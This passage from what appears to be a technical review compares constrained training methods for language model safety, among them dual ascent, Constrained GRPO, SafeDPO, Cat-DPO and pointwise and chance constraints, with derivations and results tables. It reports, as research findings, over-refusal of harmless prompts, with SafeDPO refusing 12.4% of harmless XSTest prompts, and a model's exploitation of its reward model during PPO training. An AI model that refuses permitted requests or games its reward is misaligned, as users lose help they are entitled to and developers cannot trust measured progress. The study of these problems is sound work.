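The usual guarantee for dual ascent concerns the average over a training run. Each update adds at least $\eta\,(J_k - d_k)$ to the multiplier, because the cut-off at zero can only make the result larger. Adding up $T$ updates gives

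$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(J_k(\pi_t) - d_k\big) \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_k^{(T)}}{\eta\, T}$$

where $\lambda_k^{(T)}$ is the multiplier after the last of them. If it is no more than 0.3 after 100 updates with a step size of 0.05, the average cost is at most 0.06 above the limit. The run in the table is consistent with this, because its mean cost over updates 1 to 11 averages about −0.2. But a developer who stopped after update 13 would release a model that gives the detailed answer 71% of the time.

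Last-iterate convergence is a stronger property because it requires the final policy itself to approach the best one. Li and colleagues say that Safe RLHF and the constrained preference methods from Du and colleagues and from Liu and colleagues do not guarantee this.

In principle, a developer could release the average policy by saving every policy from training and picking one at random for each prompt. This would require storing many copies of the model, and some of them would be unsafe. Averaging the weights into one network isn't equivalent, because a network's output probabilities are not linear in its weights. Pandit and colleagues list this among their objections to Lagrangian training.

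A more practical option is to test the saved models and release one that meets the limits. This works well with one limit. But if 14 costs rose and fell independently and each was below its limit half the time, only about one saved model in 16,000 would meet all 14 limits. Real costs are correlated, so the odds would be better, but they would still fall with each added category.

### Updates that look one step ahead

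The optimistic primal-dual method that Li and colleagues propose tries to remove the delay by prediction. It keeps an actual and a predicted version of both the policy and the multipliers. Each round has four steps:

1. Predict the next policy by a trial update from the actual policy, using the previous predicted multipliers.
2. Predict the next multipliers by a trial update from the actual multipliers, using the costs of the previous predicted policy.
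3. Update the actual policy, using the new predicted multipliers.
4. Update the actual multipliers, using the costs of the new predicted policy.

The convergence proof needs three assumptions. Some policy must meet every limit with a margin to spare, all rewards and costs must lie within a fixed bound $R_{\max}$, and the reference policy must give every possible response at least some minimum probability. If training can choose any probability distribution over responses, the policy and multipliers after round $t$ then satisfy

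$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star \,\|\, \pi_t)\big] + \|\lambda^\star - \lambda_t\|^2 \;\le\; C\rho^{\,t-1}, \qquad 0 < \rho < 1$$

for some constant $C$. The bound on the remaining error therefore shrinks by the same factor each round, although this can still be slow. Halving it takes about 69 rounds if $\rho = 0.99$ and about 6,900 if $\rho = 0.9999$. The proof covers any number of limits, but the multiplier step that it suggests is $1/(3\sqrt{K}R_{\max})$. With $R_{\max} = 10$, this is 0.033 for one limit and 0.009 for 14.

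For a neural network, Li and colleagues prove the weaker result that the final policy approaches a neighbourhood of the best policy the network can represent. The size of the neighbourhood depends on the errors in each update and on the minimum response probability. That minimum is tiny for real text. A 200-word response in which each word had a 10% chance would have a probability of $10^{-200}$, so the bound may be too loose to be of much use for a language model.

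Li and colleagues first tested the method on a problem with one prompt and two responses. The response with the higher reward could appear at most 30% of the time, which was already its share under the reference policy, so the best solution was to keep that policy. With a step size of 0.6, ordinary updates kept oscillating, while the optimistic ones settled.

They then trained Alpaca-7B with Safe RLHF's reward and cost models, choosing large step sizes, including 0.5 for the multiplier, to make ordinary training unstable. The optimistic version met its safety limit and scored better on both reward and safety. This shows that it works better with large steps, but an ordinary run with smaller steps might have done just as well. The evaluation used the same reward and cost models as the training, so it can't show whether people would find the answers safer.

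The language model version was also simpler than the one in the proof. It updated the policy in the usual way and used a prediction only for the multiplier, replacing the current gradient $g_t$ with $2g_t - g_{t-1}$. For example, if the amount by which a cost exceeds its limit falls from 1.8 to 1.3, the multiplier update uses 0.8. This requires storing only one extra number per limit. In the two-response example, this correction raises the largest stable step size for the multiplier from about 0.031 to 0.049.

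A more basic change helps far more in that example. If training samples new responses after each policy update and uses their costs to update the multiplier, the swings shrink at any step size up to about 0.44. This requires a second round of sampling, and noise would lower the limit in practice, but a fair test of the optimistic method should include this alternative.

### Normalizing before or after the sum

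Some algorithms also cause instability by rescaling scores. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each response's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. This result, the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the response's probability. GRPO is attractive because it needs no critic, whereas other methods would require one for every cost. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) found in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* that combining GRPO with multipliers in the obvious way distorts the multipliers.

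Suppose a group has four responses and one cost, with a multiplier of 1.

| Response | Reward | Cost | Reward minus cost | Advantage if the sum is normalized | Advantage if each part is normalized first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | −9 | −0.90 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 | −10 | −1.09 | −2 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.09 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |

A and B are equally harmful, but A is more helpful. Normalizing the sum leaves a difference of only 0.2 between them, because the large spread in cost inflates the standard deviation. Normalizing the rewards and costs separately gives a difference of 2.

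In general, let $Z_r$ and $Z_k$ be the separately normalized reward and costs, $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_k$ their standard deviations before normalization, and $\sigma_s$ the standard deviation of the combined score. Normalizing the sum gives the advantage

$$A = \frac{\sigma_r}{\sigma_s}\, Z_r - \sum_k \frac{\lambda_k \sigma_k}{\sigma_s}\, Z_k$$

Every multiplier affects $\sigma_s$, so changing one rescales the reward and all the other costs. In the example, doubling the multiplier increases the advantage gap between A and C, which differ only in cost, from 1.99 to 2.00, and halves the gap between A and B, which differ only in reward. The higher multiplier therefore barely strengthens the pressure against harm and mostly weakens the pressure to be helpful. With separate normalization, the same change raises the cost gap from 2 to 4 and leaves the reward gap at 2.

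Normalizing the sum keeps the original proportions within a group, since a cost difference of ten points still counts ten times as much as a reward difference of one, but it distorts them between groups. If four responses to a harmless question have the same rewards as in the table but no cost, the reward gap after normalization is 2 instead of 0.2. Dividing by the standard deviation restores the reward to full strength in any group whose costs are all equal, even if the multipliers give it very little weight.

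This probably explains what Girgis and colleagues saw when they trained a model to drive. With the sum of the weights normalized, the weight on staying within the drivable area rose almost to its maximum, and the weight on the main reward fell almost to zero. The car still missed its drivable-area target, but its progress along the route, which was part of the main reward, kept improving.

Their remedy, Constrained GRPO, normalizes each part before applying the multipliers. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't preserve the original objective. In the table, A and D now tie, although the harmless response D is nine points ahead on the original score. Separate normalization can also magnify trivial differences. If two responses in a group have costs of −8.0 and the other two have costs of −8.1, all four are safe, but their normalized costs are as far apart as if the raw costs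 were 10 and 0.

Girgis and colleagues use yes-or-no costs, which avoids that problem and makes each threshold a permitted rate of violations. However, if all the responses in a group violate a limit, their normalized costs are zero and the group provides no signal against the harm, whatever the multiplier. As with one-shot dualization, the effect would be worst for the categories that the starting model handles worst.

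They first compared the two versions in a simulated grid, where an agent had to reach a goal. It could step on lava no more than 1% of the time, and the same limit applied to running low on battery. Normalizing the sum pushed both rates close to zero early in training, and results varied more between runs. With separate normalization, the rates rose towards their limits and training was steadier.

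The driving test used a three-billion-parameter model that processes camera images, with targets of 99% each for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and driving in the right direction. The overall driving score is on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training method | Real scenes | Artificial scenes that need a correction |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| Constrained GRPO, sum normalized | 0.743 | 0.436 |
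| Constrained GRPO, parts normalized | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| Lagrangian training with a critic | 0.737 | 0.536 |

Separate normalization helped in both real and artificial scenes, but the older approach with a critic did better in the artificial ones. The model with separate normalization also missed all three targets on the real scenes, most clearly the one for staying on the road, where it reached 92.8%.

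The test closest to language model alignment used school arithmetic problems. The models had to keep their answers short while meeting targets for correctness, format and whole-number answers. The share of correct answers on test problems was as follows:

| Model size | Target | Sum normalized | Parts normalized | Lagrangian training with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 75% | 64.0% | 71.2% | 60.4% |
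| 3 billion | 90% | 75.1% | 80.2% | 64.2% |
| 7 billion | 95% | 73.1% | 88.7% | 89.1% |

Girgis and colleagues report that the models met these targets on the training problems, but none met its correctness target on the test problems. Stable multipliers therefore don't ensure that a limit holds on new prompts. A developer who needed to meet a 95% target in use would have to set a stricter one in training.

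*JudgePanel* (2026), which trains a language model to judge other models' answers, uses separate normalization without constraints. Its algorithm, GDPO, normalizes each reward and then adds them up with fixed weights. In the arithmetic test, GDPO got 76.8% right with the largest model, compared with 88.7% for Constrained GRPO. The adjustable multipliers therefore probably contributed to Constrained GRPO's score, along with the normalization.

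The weights in Constrained GRPO, including the weight on the reward, always add up to one. This keeps them bounded, but it also means that raising one lowers the others. Girgis and colleagues warn that a limit no policy can meet could dominate training and stall progress on the rest.

### Replacing the adaptive multipliers

Other methods remove the separate multiplier update altogether. Dhillon, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *L3Ms*, use a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that grows as a cost approaches its limit. They fine-tune a model on example conversations while requiring minimum average scores for other properties, which is the same as setting limits on costs. In the notation used here, the barrier gives cost $k$ the weight

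$$\hat{\lambda}_k = \frac{\mu}{K \max(d_k - J_k,\; \mu^2)}$$

With one limit and $\mu = 0.1$, the weight is 0.1 when the cost is one point below the limit, 1 when it is 0.1 below, and 10 when it reaches or exceeds the limit. The weight depends only on the current cost, so it doesn't accumulate while the policy adjusts. Training gradually reduces $\mu$, which makes the barrier steeper at the limit and weaker elsewhere. As $\mu$ approaches zero, so does the weight on any limit that isn't binding, as complementary slackness requires. Dhillon and colleagues say that convergence isn't guaranteed for a language model.

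The weight also has a ceiling of $1/(K\mu)$. With 14 limits and a final $\mu$ of 0.01, no weight can exceed about 7. If a category needed a multiplier of 10, training would end with its limit broken. Adding categories lowers the ceiling, so $\mu$ has to be reduced further.

Dhillon and colleagues trained ten versions of the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model with different minimum and maximum response lengths, and the average length fell within the required range for all ten. They also compared the barrier with learned multipliers under seven combinations of minimum helpfulness and harmlessness scores. Both methods met the minimums, but learned multipliers overshot them and fitted the example conversations slightly less well, with an average loss of at least 0.822, compared with 0.804 to 0.820 for the barrier. The team found learned multipliers extremely sensitive to the learning rate, so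 part of this small gap may come from tuning.

Pandit and colleagues replace the multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only while the limit is broken. They maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda \max\big(0,\; \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] - d\big)$$

less the KL penalty. This differs from a fixed weight on the cost, which continues to push after the limit is met. In the two-response example, a fixed weight of 0.9 would almost eliminate the detailed answer, whereas a rectified penalty of 0.9 would stop at the 50% that the limit allows. Any penalty above the right multiplier of 0.125 would lead to the same policy, so the exact value matters much less.

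Their guarantee has a short proof, which leaves out the KL penalty. The best policy that meets the limit incurs no penalty, so the policy that maximizes the penalized objective must score at least as well on that objective. Its violation, multiplied by $\lambda$, is therefore at most the amount by which its reward exceeds that of the best policy that meets the limit. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, a penalty of $\lambda \ge R_{\max}/\varepsilon$ keeps the violation to at most $\varepsilon$. Pandit and colleagues allow rewards between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, but then the difference in reward can be twice as large, so the penalty must double too. The argument extends to $K$ limits with the same penalty on each, and $\varepsilon$ then bounds the sum of the violations. It assumes that training finds the best policy, and it limits the average cost, not the cost of each response.

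Pandit and colleagues chose a moderate penalty by trial and error. The best evidence for the penalty is the large gain in safe responses when they added it to their new cost model. In theory, a large enough penalty and a well-adjusted multiplier lead to the same policy, so the gain probably comes from differences during training. On 1,172 prompts, human reviewers also preferred the full method to Safe RLHF 59.5% of the time on harmlessness and 54.4% on helpfulness, with ties counted as half. The full method differs from Safe RLHF in its cost model as well as the penalty. Against SACPO, which applies preference training in stages, the harmlessness figure was only 51.9%.

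*The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier system from Meta in which rule-based checks and language models passed a response only if it met all its constraints. Training then made responses more likely if they passed and had a high reward, and less likely if they failed and had a low one. Each type of task, such as coding or safety, had its own judges, reward model and training settings. The paper claims theoretical guarantees, but the method doesn't set a permitted violation rate for each kind of harm.

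Xu and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on five tasks. Their method beat PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that Safe RLHF also uses, by 12.5% on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult questions, and by 5% on a coding test. Their method kept improving, but PPO's coding results fell sharply partway through training, which they attribute to exploitation of the reward model. Safety was only one of the five tasks, so the results give little evidence of how many harm categories such judges could handle.

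| Method | Still to tune | Effect of another limit |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic barrier | Thresholds, starting value of $\mu$ and how fast it falls | One more running average, and a lower ceiling on every weight |
| Rectified penalty | Thresholds and penalty size | One more penalty to switch on and off |
| Judges | Judges, reward model and training settings for each task | One more judge, with its own false alarms |

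Rare categories remain difficult with a barrier or a rectified penalty, because both need an estimate of each category's current cost. Suppose a policy gives harmful answers to 5% of self-harm prompts and the limit is 2%. A batch with six such prompts contains no harmful answer 74% of the time, so a rectified penalty based on that batch alone would usually be off when it should be on. Dual ascent is less sensitive to this noise because the multiplier adds up evidence from many batches. A running average would help the penalty in the same way, as it does in the barrier method, but measuring a 2% rate to within about half a percentage point takes nearly 800 responses. Collecting that many takes about 130 batches at six per batch, and the policy changes during that time.

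## Limits applied to preference pairs and single responses

Measuring a rare harm by sampling responses during training takes a long time. Preference training uses stored examples instead, so a developer can build the limit into each pair of responses or each single response. Among the methods that do this, only Cat-DPO sets a separate constraint for each harm category. Two others pool all harms but address a problem that category limits leave open, since a category with an acceptable average can still include a few serious failures.

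### Putting safety into the order of the pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the reward model from preference training. It inverts the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which gives the reward as $r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when the Bradley–Terry model compares two responses to the same prompt, which leaves a loss that contains only the policy and the reference policy:

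$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(g)\big], \qquad g = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

The gap $g$ starts at zero, and training widens it by making the preferred response $y_w$ more likely relative to the other response $y_l$.

If the preferences concern only helpfulness, DPO will favour a dangerous answer whenever annotators found it more useful. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) corrects this by changing the pairs. It returns to Dai and colleagues' original strict condition that no response may have a positive cost, and expresses it by giving every unsafe response a reward of minus infinity. The best policy then never produces an unsafe response and chooses among the safe ones by reward. This requires the reference policy to give safe responses at least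 some minimum probability on every prompt, which it would normally do because it can refuse.

With such a reward, a safe response always beats an unsafe one. SafeDPO applies this rule directly to the data:

| More helpful response | Other response | Treatment of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe or unsafe | Keep |
| Unsafe | Safe | Swap, so that the safe response wins |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Discard |

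The method needs only a helpfulness choice and two safety labels per pair, with no cost model or multiplier. But it discards the most data in the categories where the starting model is least safe. If 90% of the model's responses in a category are unsafe, and the two responses in a pair are independent, 81% of the pairs in that category are discarded because both responses are unsafe.

Kim and colleagues also add a safety margin $\Delta$ to pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, replacing $\log \sigma(g)$ with $\log \sigma(g - \Delta)$. The gradient that widens the gap $g$ is then scaled by $\sigma(\Delta - g)$. Without a margin, this factor falls from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.007 when $g$ reaches 5. With a margin of 10, it is still 0.99 when $g$ reaches 5.

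*BSO* (2026), a paper on a rival method, objects that the margin is a heuristic that doesn't follow from the objective. Kim and colleagues prove that it leaves the best policy unchanged. The ideal gap between a safe and an unsafe response is infinite, so adding a margin of 10 makes no difference. The margin does matter when labels are imperfect. If a tenth of such pairs had their safety labels swapped, the loss would be lowest at a gap of 2.2 without a margin and 12.1 with a margin of 10. On real data, the margin probably changes both the policy that training aims for and how quickly training reaches it.

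For the main test, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca-7B on about 27,000 entries from PKU-SafeRLHF. The Safe RLHF cost model classified about 97% of SafeDPO's responses as safe, and GPT-4 classified all of them as safe. Most of this safety came from the reordering, because the share of safe responses was already high with no margin. Models from 1.5 to 13 billion parameters scored between 95.5% and 97.9%. Five human annotators judged responses to 100 questions and gave SafeDPO a safety score of 0.943, Safe RLHF 0.932, and the starting model 0.43.

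The strict condition can make a model refuse harmless prompts that sound dangerous. XSTest, a benchmark of 250 harmless and 200 harmful prompts, includes some of these, such as a question about killing someone in a video game.

| Method | Harmless prompts refused | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO, keeping only pairs with a safe winner | 0.4% | 26.5% |
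| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

The second row suggests that the swapped pairs are essential, since removing the bad examples without reversing them barely improved safety. Kim and colleagues attribute the refusals to the strict condition, which makes the model cautious about anything that resembles a harmful request. The choice of training responses may contribute too. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) argues that developers often choose pairs for DPO safety training without checking whether the responses are natural for the model, which reinforces refusal as a shortcut.

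A trained model can also still produce unsafe responses, even though their theoretical probability is zero. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes findings that DPO teaches a model to suppress harmful behaviour without removing it, which would help explain why adversarial prompts can still bring it back.

### A separate margin for each category

SafeDPO uses one safety label and one margin for all harms, although some categories are much harder to train than others. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) sorted prompts into eleven harm categories and measured how often three DPO-trained models gave harmful responses. The rate was 29.7% in categories that each made up less than 5% of the training data, and 16.5% in the others. It was 32.6% for economic harm, which made up 3.4% of the training prompts, and 8.3% for physical harm, which made up 12.2%. Scarce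 data is a plausible cause, though the rare categories may also be harder for other reasons.

Cat-DPO, which Yang and colleagues released in April 2026, sets a separate safety constraint with its own adaptive margin for each harm category. The margin tightens while the model still produces unsafe responses in that category and relaxes once the model has improved. The strength of training therefore adjusts to the current difficulty of each category instead of following one rate for all harms.

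Suppose SafeDPO's loss uses a margin of 10 for self-harm and 2 for violence, and a pair from each category has reached a gap of 4. The push is still 0.998 on the self-harm pair but has dropped to 0.12 on the violence pair. Once the model handles self-harm better and the self-harm margin is lowered to 2, the push on that pair drops to 0.12 as well.

This feedback resembles dual ascent, but a relaxed margin is less risky than a multiplier of zero, which removes the penalty. With this kind of loss, the safe response is still the preferred response in its pair however small the margin is, so training never rewards the unsafe one.

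The Cat-DPO abstract reports tests with two language models and six preference-learning baselines. Cat-DPO improved average helpfulness and harmlessness, reduced the variance in safety between categories and narrowed the gap in safety rates between a model's safest and least safe categories. The abstract doesn't give the size of these gains. These results are the most direct evidence that treating harm categories separately makes a language model more evenly safe, and they come from preference training, without separate cost models or multipliers on sampled responses.

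Variance and the best-to-worst gap are imperfect measures of success because they can shrink when the safest category gets worse. For example, if a model's safety rates in two categories were 98% and 80% and the first fell to 90%, the gap would narrow from 18 points to 10 although neither category had become safer. Cat-DPO's average harmlessness improved, so this is unlikely to be the full explanation, but an individual category could still have gotten worse.

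The gap also tends to narrow when a model improves in every category. The staged training method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* cut the harmful rate to 7.5% in the rare categories and 4.4% in the others. The difference fell from 13.2 percentage points to 3.1, but the rate in the rare categories was still about 1.7 times the rate in the others, compared with 1.8 times before.

Chance also adds to the gap. If 14 categories all had a true safety rate of 90% and each were tested on 50 prompts, the best and worst measured rates would still differ by about 14 percentage points on average. Any report of a smaller gap should therefore also include the safety rate in the method's worst category and the number of prompts used to measure it.

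### Serious failures within one category

A model that is equally safe across harm categories can still fail badly on a few prompts. A category's overall unsafe rate can also mislead. In the benchmark from *Who Judges the Judges?*, illegal and non-compliant activities had the lowest average unsafe rate of the seven categories, 18.27%, but the highest rate of violations that a user could readily act on, 13.28%. A 20% limit on unsafe responses would pass this category but reject sexual and vulgar content, at 23.03%.

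Limits for each severity level are one remedy, if the data has reliable severity labels. Another is to limit the tail of the cost distribution, meaning its worst few values. Suppose a policy answers 100 self-harm prompts, and 95 responses have a cost of −4. The remaining five could be mildly or extremely harmful:

| Cost of the other five | Mean cost | Share above 0 | Mean of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
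| +2 each | −3.7 | 5% | +2 |
| +20 each | −2.8 | 5% | +20 |

Both policies satisfy a limit of 0 on the mean cost. A chance constraint limits the share of responses whose cost exceeds some value, so it can exclude both policies but can't distinguish between them. The conditional value at risk (CVaR), here the mean cost of the worst 5% of responses, clearly differs between the two.

For costs that can't be negative, a limit on the mean gives some protection. If the mean is at most 0.1, no more than 10% of responses can have a cost above 1. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, prove that the protection can be this weak. In their construction, a small share of examples lies just above the unacceptable level and the rest are at zero. For example, if 9% of the costs are 1.1 and the rest are zero, the mean is 0.099. Log-odds costs can be negative, so a limit on their mean doesn't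 guarantee even this protection.

### A multiplier for every training example

Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, published in July, go further than category limits and constrain every training example. Their reference policy is a helpful but unsafe model. Training keeps the new policy close to it on ordinary instructions while requiring, for each individual prompt,

$$\pi(\text{refusal} \mid x) \ge \varepsilon_U \;\text{ if } x \text{ is harmful}, \qquad \pi(\text{refusal} \mid x) \le \varepsilon_H \;\text{ if } x \text{ is harmless}$$

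The second condition guards against over-refusal, which most constrained methods only measure after training.

Each example $i$ has its own multiplier $\lambda_i$. The method also adds a quadratic penalty, which turns the Lagrangian into an augmented Lagrangian. If $v_i$ is the amount by which an example breaks its limit (negative if it meets the limit) and $q$ sets the strength of the penalty, training pushes on that example with weight

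$$w_i = \max(0,\; \lambda_i + 2 q\, v_i)$$

Suppose $q = 0.5$ and two harmful prompts each have a multiplier of 0.2, with violations of −0.3 and +0.1. Their average violation is −0.1, so a single multiplier applied to the average would decrease. The pointwise weights are 0 for the first prompt and 0.3 for the second, and dual ascent then raises the second prompt's multiplier. The weight changes immediately with the current violation, while the multiplier accumulates past violations.

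Hounie and colleagues add the penalty because a neural network's behaviour is not a convex function of its weights, so even the best multipliers for an ordinary Lagrangian may fail to produce a model that meets its limits. The augmented Lagrangian also worked better in their experiments.

When every example has its own limit, one mislabelled prompt could make the limits impossible to meet. The method therefore has an optional relaxation that loosens example $i$'s limit by $u_i$, with a penalty of $\gamma u_i^2$. At the solution, the penalty's derivative, $2\gamma u_i$, equals the multiplier $\lambda_i$, so $u_i = \lambda_i / (2\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 10$, the limit is loosened by 0.2 for an example with a multiplier of 4 and is unchanged for one with a multiplier of zero. This helps with labelling mistakes, but it would also loosen the limit on a correctly labelled dangerous request that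 the model is slow to refuse, because that request gets a high multiplier too.

The safety experiment used the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model, first fine-tuned on a set of long instruction-and-response pairs from the Alpaca data. The harmful prompts came from a 12,000-example subset of BeaverTails and were paired with standard refusals. On test examples, the three ways of enforcing the limit compared as follows:

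| Enforcement | Mean of the worst 5% of constraint values | Mean divergence from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 0.32 | 1.9 |
| Limit on the average | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Limit on every example | 0.09 | 0.19 |

The pointwise model had the smallest tail and stayed closest to the helpful reference policy. It refused every harmful BeaverTails prompt in the test, and its score fell by 5% on AlpacaEval, an automatic comparison of answers to ordinary instructions. The other methods' scores fell by 9% to reach the same refusal rate.

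On prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, the Safe RLHF cost model classified 96% of the pointwise model's responses as harmless, compared with 53% and 78% for two models with average limits. SafeDPO reached 45% and 47%, and its results varied by 20 to 30 points between runs. These runs probably don't show SafeDPO at its best, since Kim and colleagues obtained about 97% for it from the same cost model, though with different training data and a different starting model.

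A stricter average limit isn't an adequate substitute for pointwise limits, according to a separate test by Hounie and colleagues. When they trained a model to rank text passages, tightening the average limit or increasing a fixed penalty improved the typical example but left the large violations almost unchanged.

Another of their experiments compared kinds of prompt, not kinds of harm. Models learned when to call a software tool, ask a follow-up question or say that they couldn't answer. An average limit improved performance on unanswerable requests at the expense of follow-up questions, whereas pointwise limits improved both more evenly. Pointwise limits also made the tail about half as large, but the average divergence from the reference policy was slightly higher, at 7.5 compared with 7.

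The safety results aren't broken down by harm category. In principle, pointwise limits protect against rare harms because good results on common prompts can't offset a failure on a rare one. But each multiplier is tied to a stored training prompt, and 20 examples of a category give the model little basis for handling new requests of that kind. The method also teaches a single response, refusal, which isn't always the best answer to someone at risk of self-harm.

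### Limiting how many examples get worse

The chance-constrained method of Entesari and Fazlyab, published in September 2026, is for models that have already had safety training. Further fine-tuning can undo that training, especially if the new data contains harmful examples. The method keeps a set of prompts with safe responses $y_i$ and measures how much less likely each response has become since fine-tuning began:

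$$\delta_i = \log \pi_0(y_i \mid x_i) - \log \pi(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the model before fine-tuning. The constraint allows at most a share $\alpha$ of the examples to have $\delta_i$ above a threshold $\tau$. The main experiments use $\tau = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, so at most 5% of the safe responses may lose more than about a tenth of their probability. The constraint limits how often safety examples deteriorate, and it controls the probability of a harmful answer only indirectly.

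A count of violations changes in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient. Entesari and Fazlyab replace each example's contribution with a ramp, $\max(0,\, 1 + b(\delta_i - \tau))$, which is never smaller than the count. They set $b = 10$, and with $\tau = 0.1$ the ramp simplifies to $\max(0,\, 10\,\delta_i)$. The limit that training enforces is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(0,\, \delta_i) \;\le\; 0.005$$

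In these experiments, the chance constraint thus became a strict limit on the average deterioration, which improvements on other examples could not offset. If every safe response became slightly less likely, with $\delta_i = 0.006$, the model would break this limit even though no example came near the threshold of 0.1. Unlike a pure chance constraint, the ramp also depends on how large each deterioration is. Among 1,000 examples, a single one with $\delta_i = 5$ would reach the limit on its own.

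Before each step, the method checks whether the ordinary fine-tuning update would move the model towards a violation too quickly. If so, it adds the smallest correction that prevents this, calculated from the gradients of the task loss and the constraint. Because it has no multiplier that builds up over time, it avoids the delayed reaction that makes dual ascent oscillate, although estimates from small batches can still let the model exceed its limit.

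In the experiments, three models first trained on 5,000 safe BeaverTails responses and then learned a new task from data in which half the examples were harmful. A moderation model judged their answers to 700 harmful prompts. The results for school arithmetic were:

| | Qwen 3.5-4B | Qwen 3.5-9B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers before safety training | 43.0% | 43.4% | 55.3% |
| After safety training | 35.0% | 54.6% | 78.6% |
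| After ordinary fine-tuning | 63.7% | 68.1% | 89.4% |
| After chance-constrained fine-tuning | 36.0% | 54.8% | 79.4% |
| Arithmetic accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning | 63.3% | 30.0% | 35.5% |
| Arithmetic accuracy, chance-constrained | 26.7% | 32.5% | 26.8% |

The constrained models stayed close to their harm level after safety training, but the smallest model lost more than half of its arithmetic accuracy as a result. On two simpler tasks, classifying film reviews and news articles, accuracy stayed above 90% for all three models. The constraint also limited harm with different amounts of harmful data. When the share of harmful data in the film-review task rose from 5% to 50%, harmful answers from the smallest model rose from 31.1% to 34.0% with the constraint, and from 42.5% to 54.6% without it.

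But the safety training had made two of the three models more harmful. A constraint relative to the starting point preserves the model's existing level of safety, which was poor here.

The tail results are also weaker than the method's purpose suggests. For Qwen 3.5-9B, the moderation model's 90th-percentile harm score rose from 0.781 after safety training to 0.857 after constrained fine-tuning on arithmetic. Limiting the loss of probability on stored safe responses evidently doesn't fully control the worst responses the fine-tuned model generates.

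### Costs and remaining gaps

The four methods differ less in computing cost than in the labels they need and the failures they miss.

| Method | Additional requirements | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDPO | Safety labels and one margin | An entire category can remain weak |
| Cat-DPO | Category labels and a margin for each category | A few serious failures within a category |
| Pointwise limits | One multiplier per example and a standard refusal | Prompts unlike those in training |
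| Chance constraint | A set of safe responses and about twice the time per step | Harm that the model already caused before fine-tuning |

SafeDPO needs the least compute. The constrained preference method of Liu and colleagues ran on a single 40-gigabyte GPU, but unlike SafeDPO, it relies on learned preference functions throughout training. Pointwise limits add little memory, since 12,000 multipliers fit into about 50 kilobytes. Hounie and colleagues ran all their experiments with these limits on a quarter of one Nvidia B200 GPU.

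Category limits are still needed alongside tail limits. If self-harm made up 4% of the safety examples, a chance constraint that tolerated failures on 5% of all examples could be met even if every self-harm example failed. A separate chance constraint for each category would prevent this, but estimating a small failure rate in each would require far more examples. The gradient correction would also have to satisfy up to 14 or 20 conditions in each step instead of one.

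All four methods learn from complete responses, which can be a problem for models that write out their reasoning before answering. *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) points out that a safe final answer can hide unsafe reasoning when DPO treats the two as one response, and it trains on them as separate segments. The methods also depend on stored text, so none of them directly limits the new responses that the policy generates. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest scoring the model's own responses with a reward model as a next step, which would bring back sampling during training.

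## Constraints that overlap, conflict or cannot all be met

Limits for 14 or 20 harm categories can interfere with one another. Two costs may measure the same harm, so that training counts it twice. An update that lowers one cost may raise another. Or the limits may be so strict that no policy meets them all. Overlapping costs and conflicting updates make training slower or less stable, but a policy that meets the limits still exists. If no policy can meet every limit, better training can't help, and someone has to decide which limit to relax.

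### One harm counted twice

Suppose the cost models for hate speech and discrimination give every response the same score and share a threshold. While the harm is above that threshold, both multipliers rise. Only their sum affects the policy, and it rises twice as fast as a single multiplier would. In the earlier example with two responses, training was stable up to a step size of about 0.03. With a duplicate constraint, each multiplier's step size would have to stay below about 0.016.

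A duplicate constraint doesn't change the best policy, because the two multipliers settle at values that add up to what a single multiplier would have been. Fixed weights don't adjust this way, so a weight of 0.5 on each of two identical costs puts a total weight of 1 on that harm.

The label correlations in the Peking datasets show that real harm categories overlap only partly. Merging two categories would avoid the double counting, but the merged average could hide a violation in one of them. If one cost is sometimes high when the other is low, smaller multiplier steps are safer than merging.

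### When helping one limit hurts another

In a hypothetical model with only two adjustable weights, the privacy cost falls fastest in the direction (1, 0), and the violence cost falls fastest in the direction (−0.8, 0.6). Multiplying an update's coordinates by the matching coordinates of a constraint's direction and adding the results gives how much the update helps that constraint.

| Weights on privacy and violence | Update | Improvement in privacy | Improvement in violence |
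|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | (0.2, 0.6) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 and 1 | (1.2, 0.6) | 1.2 | −0.6 |

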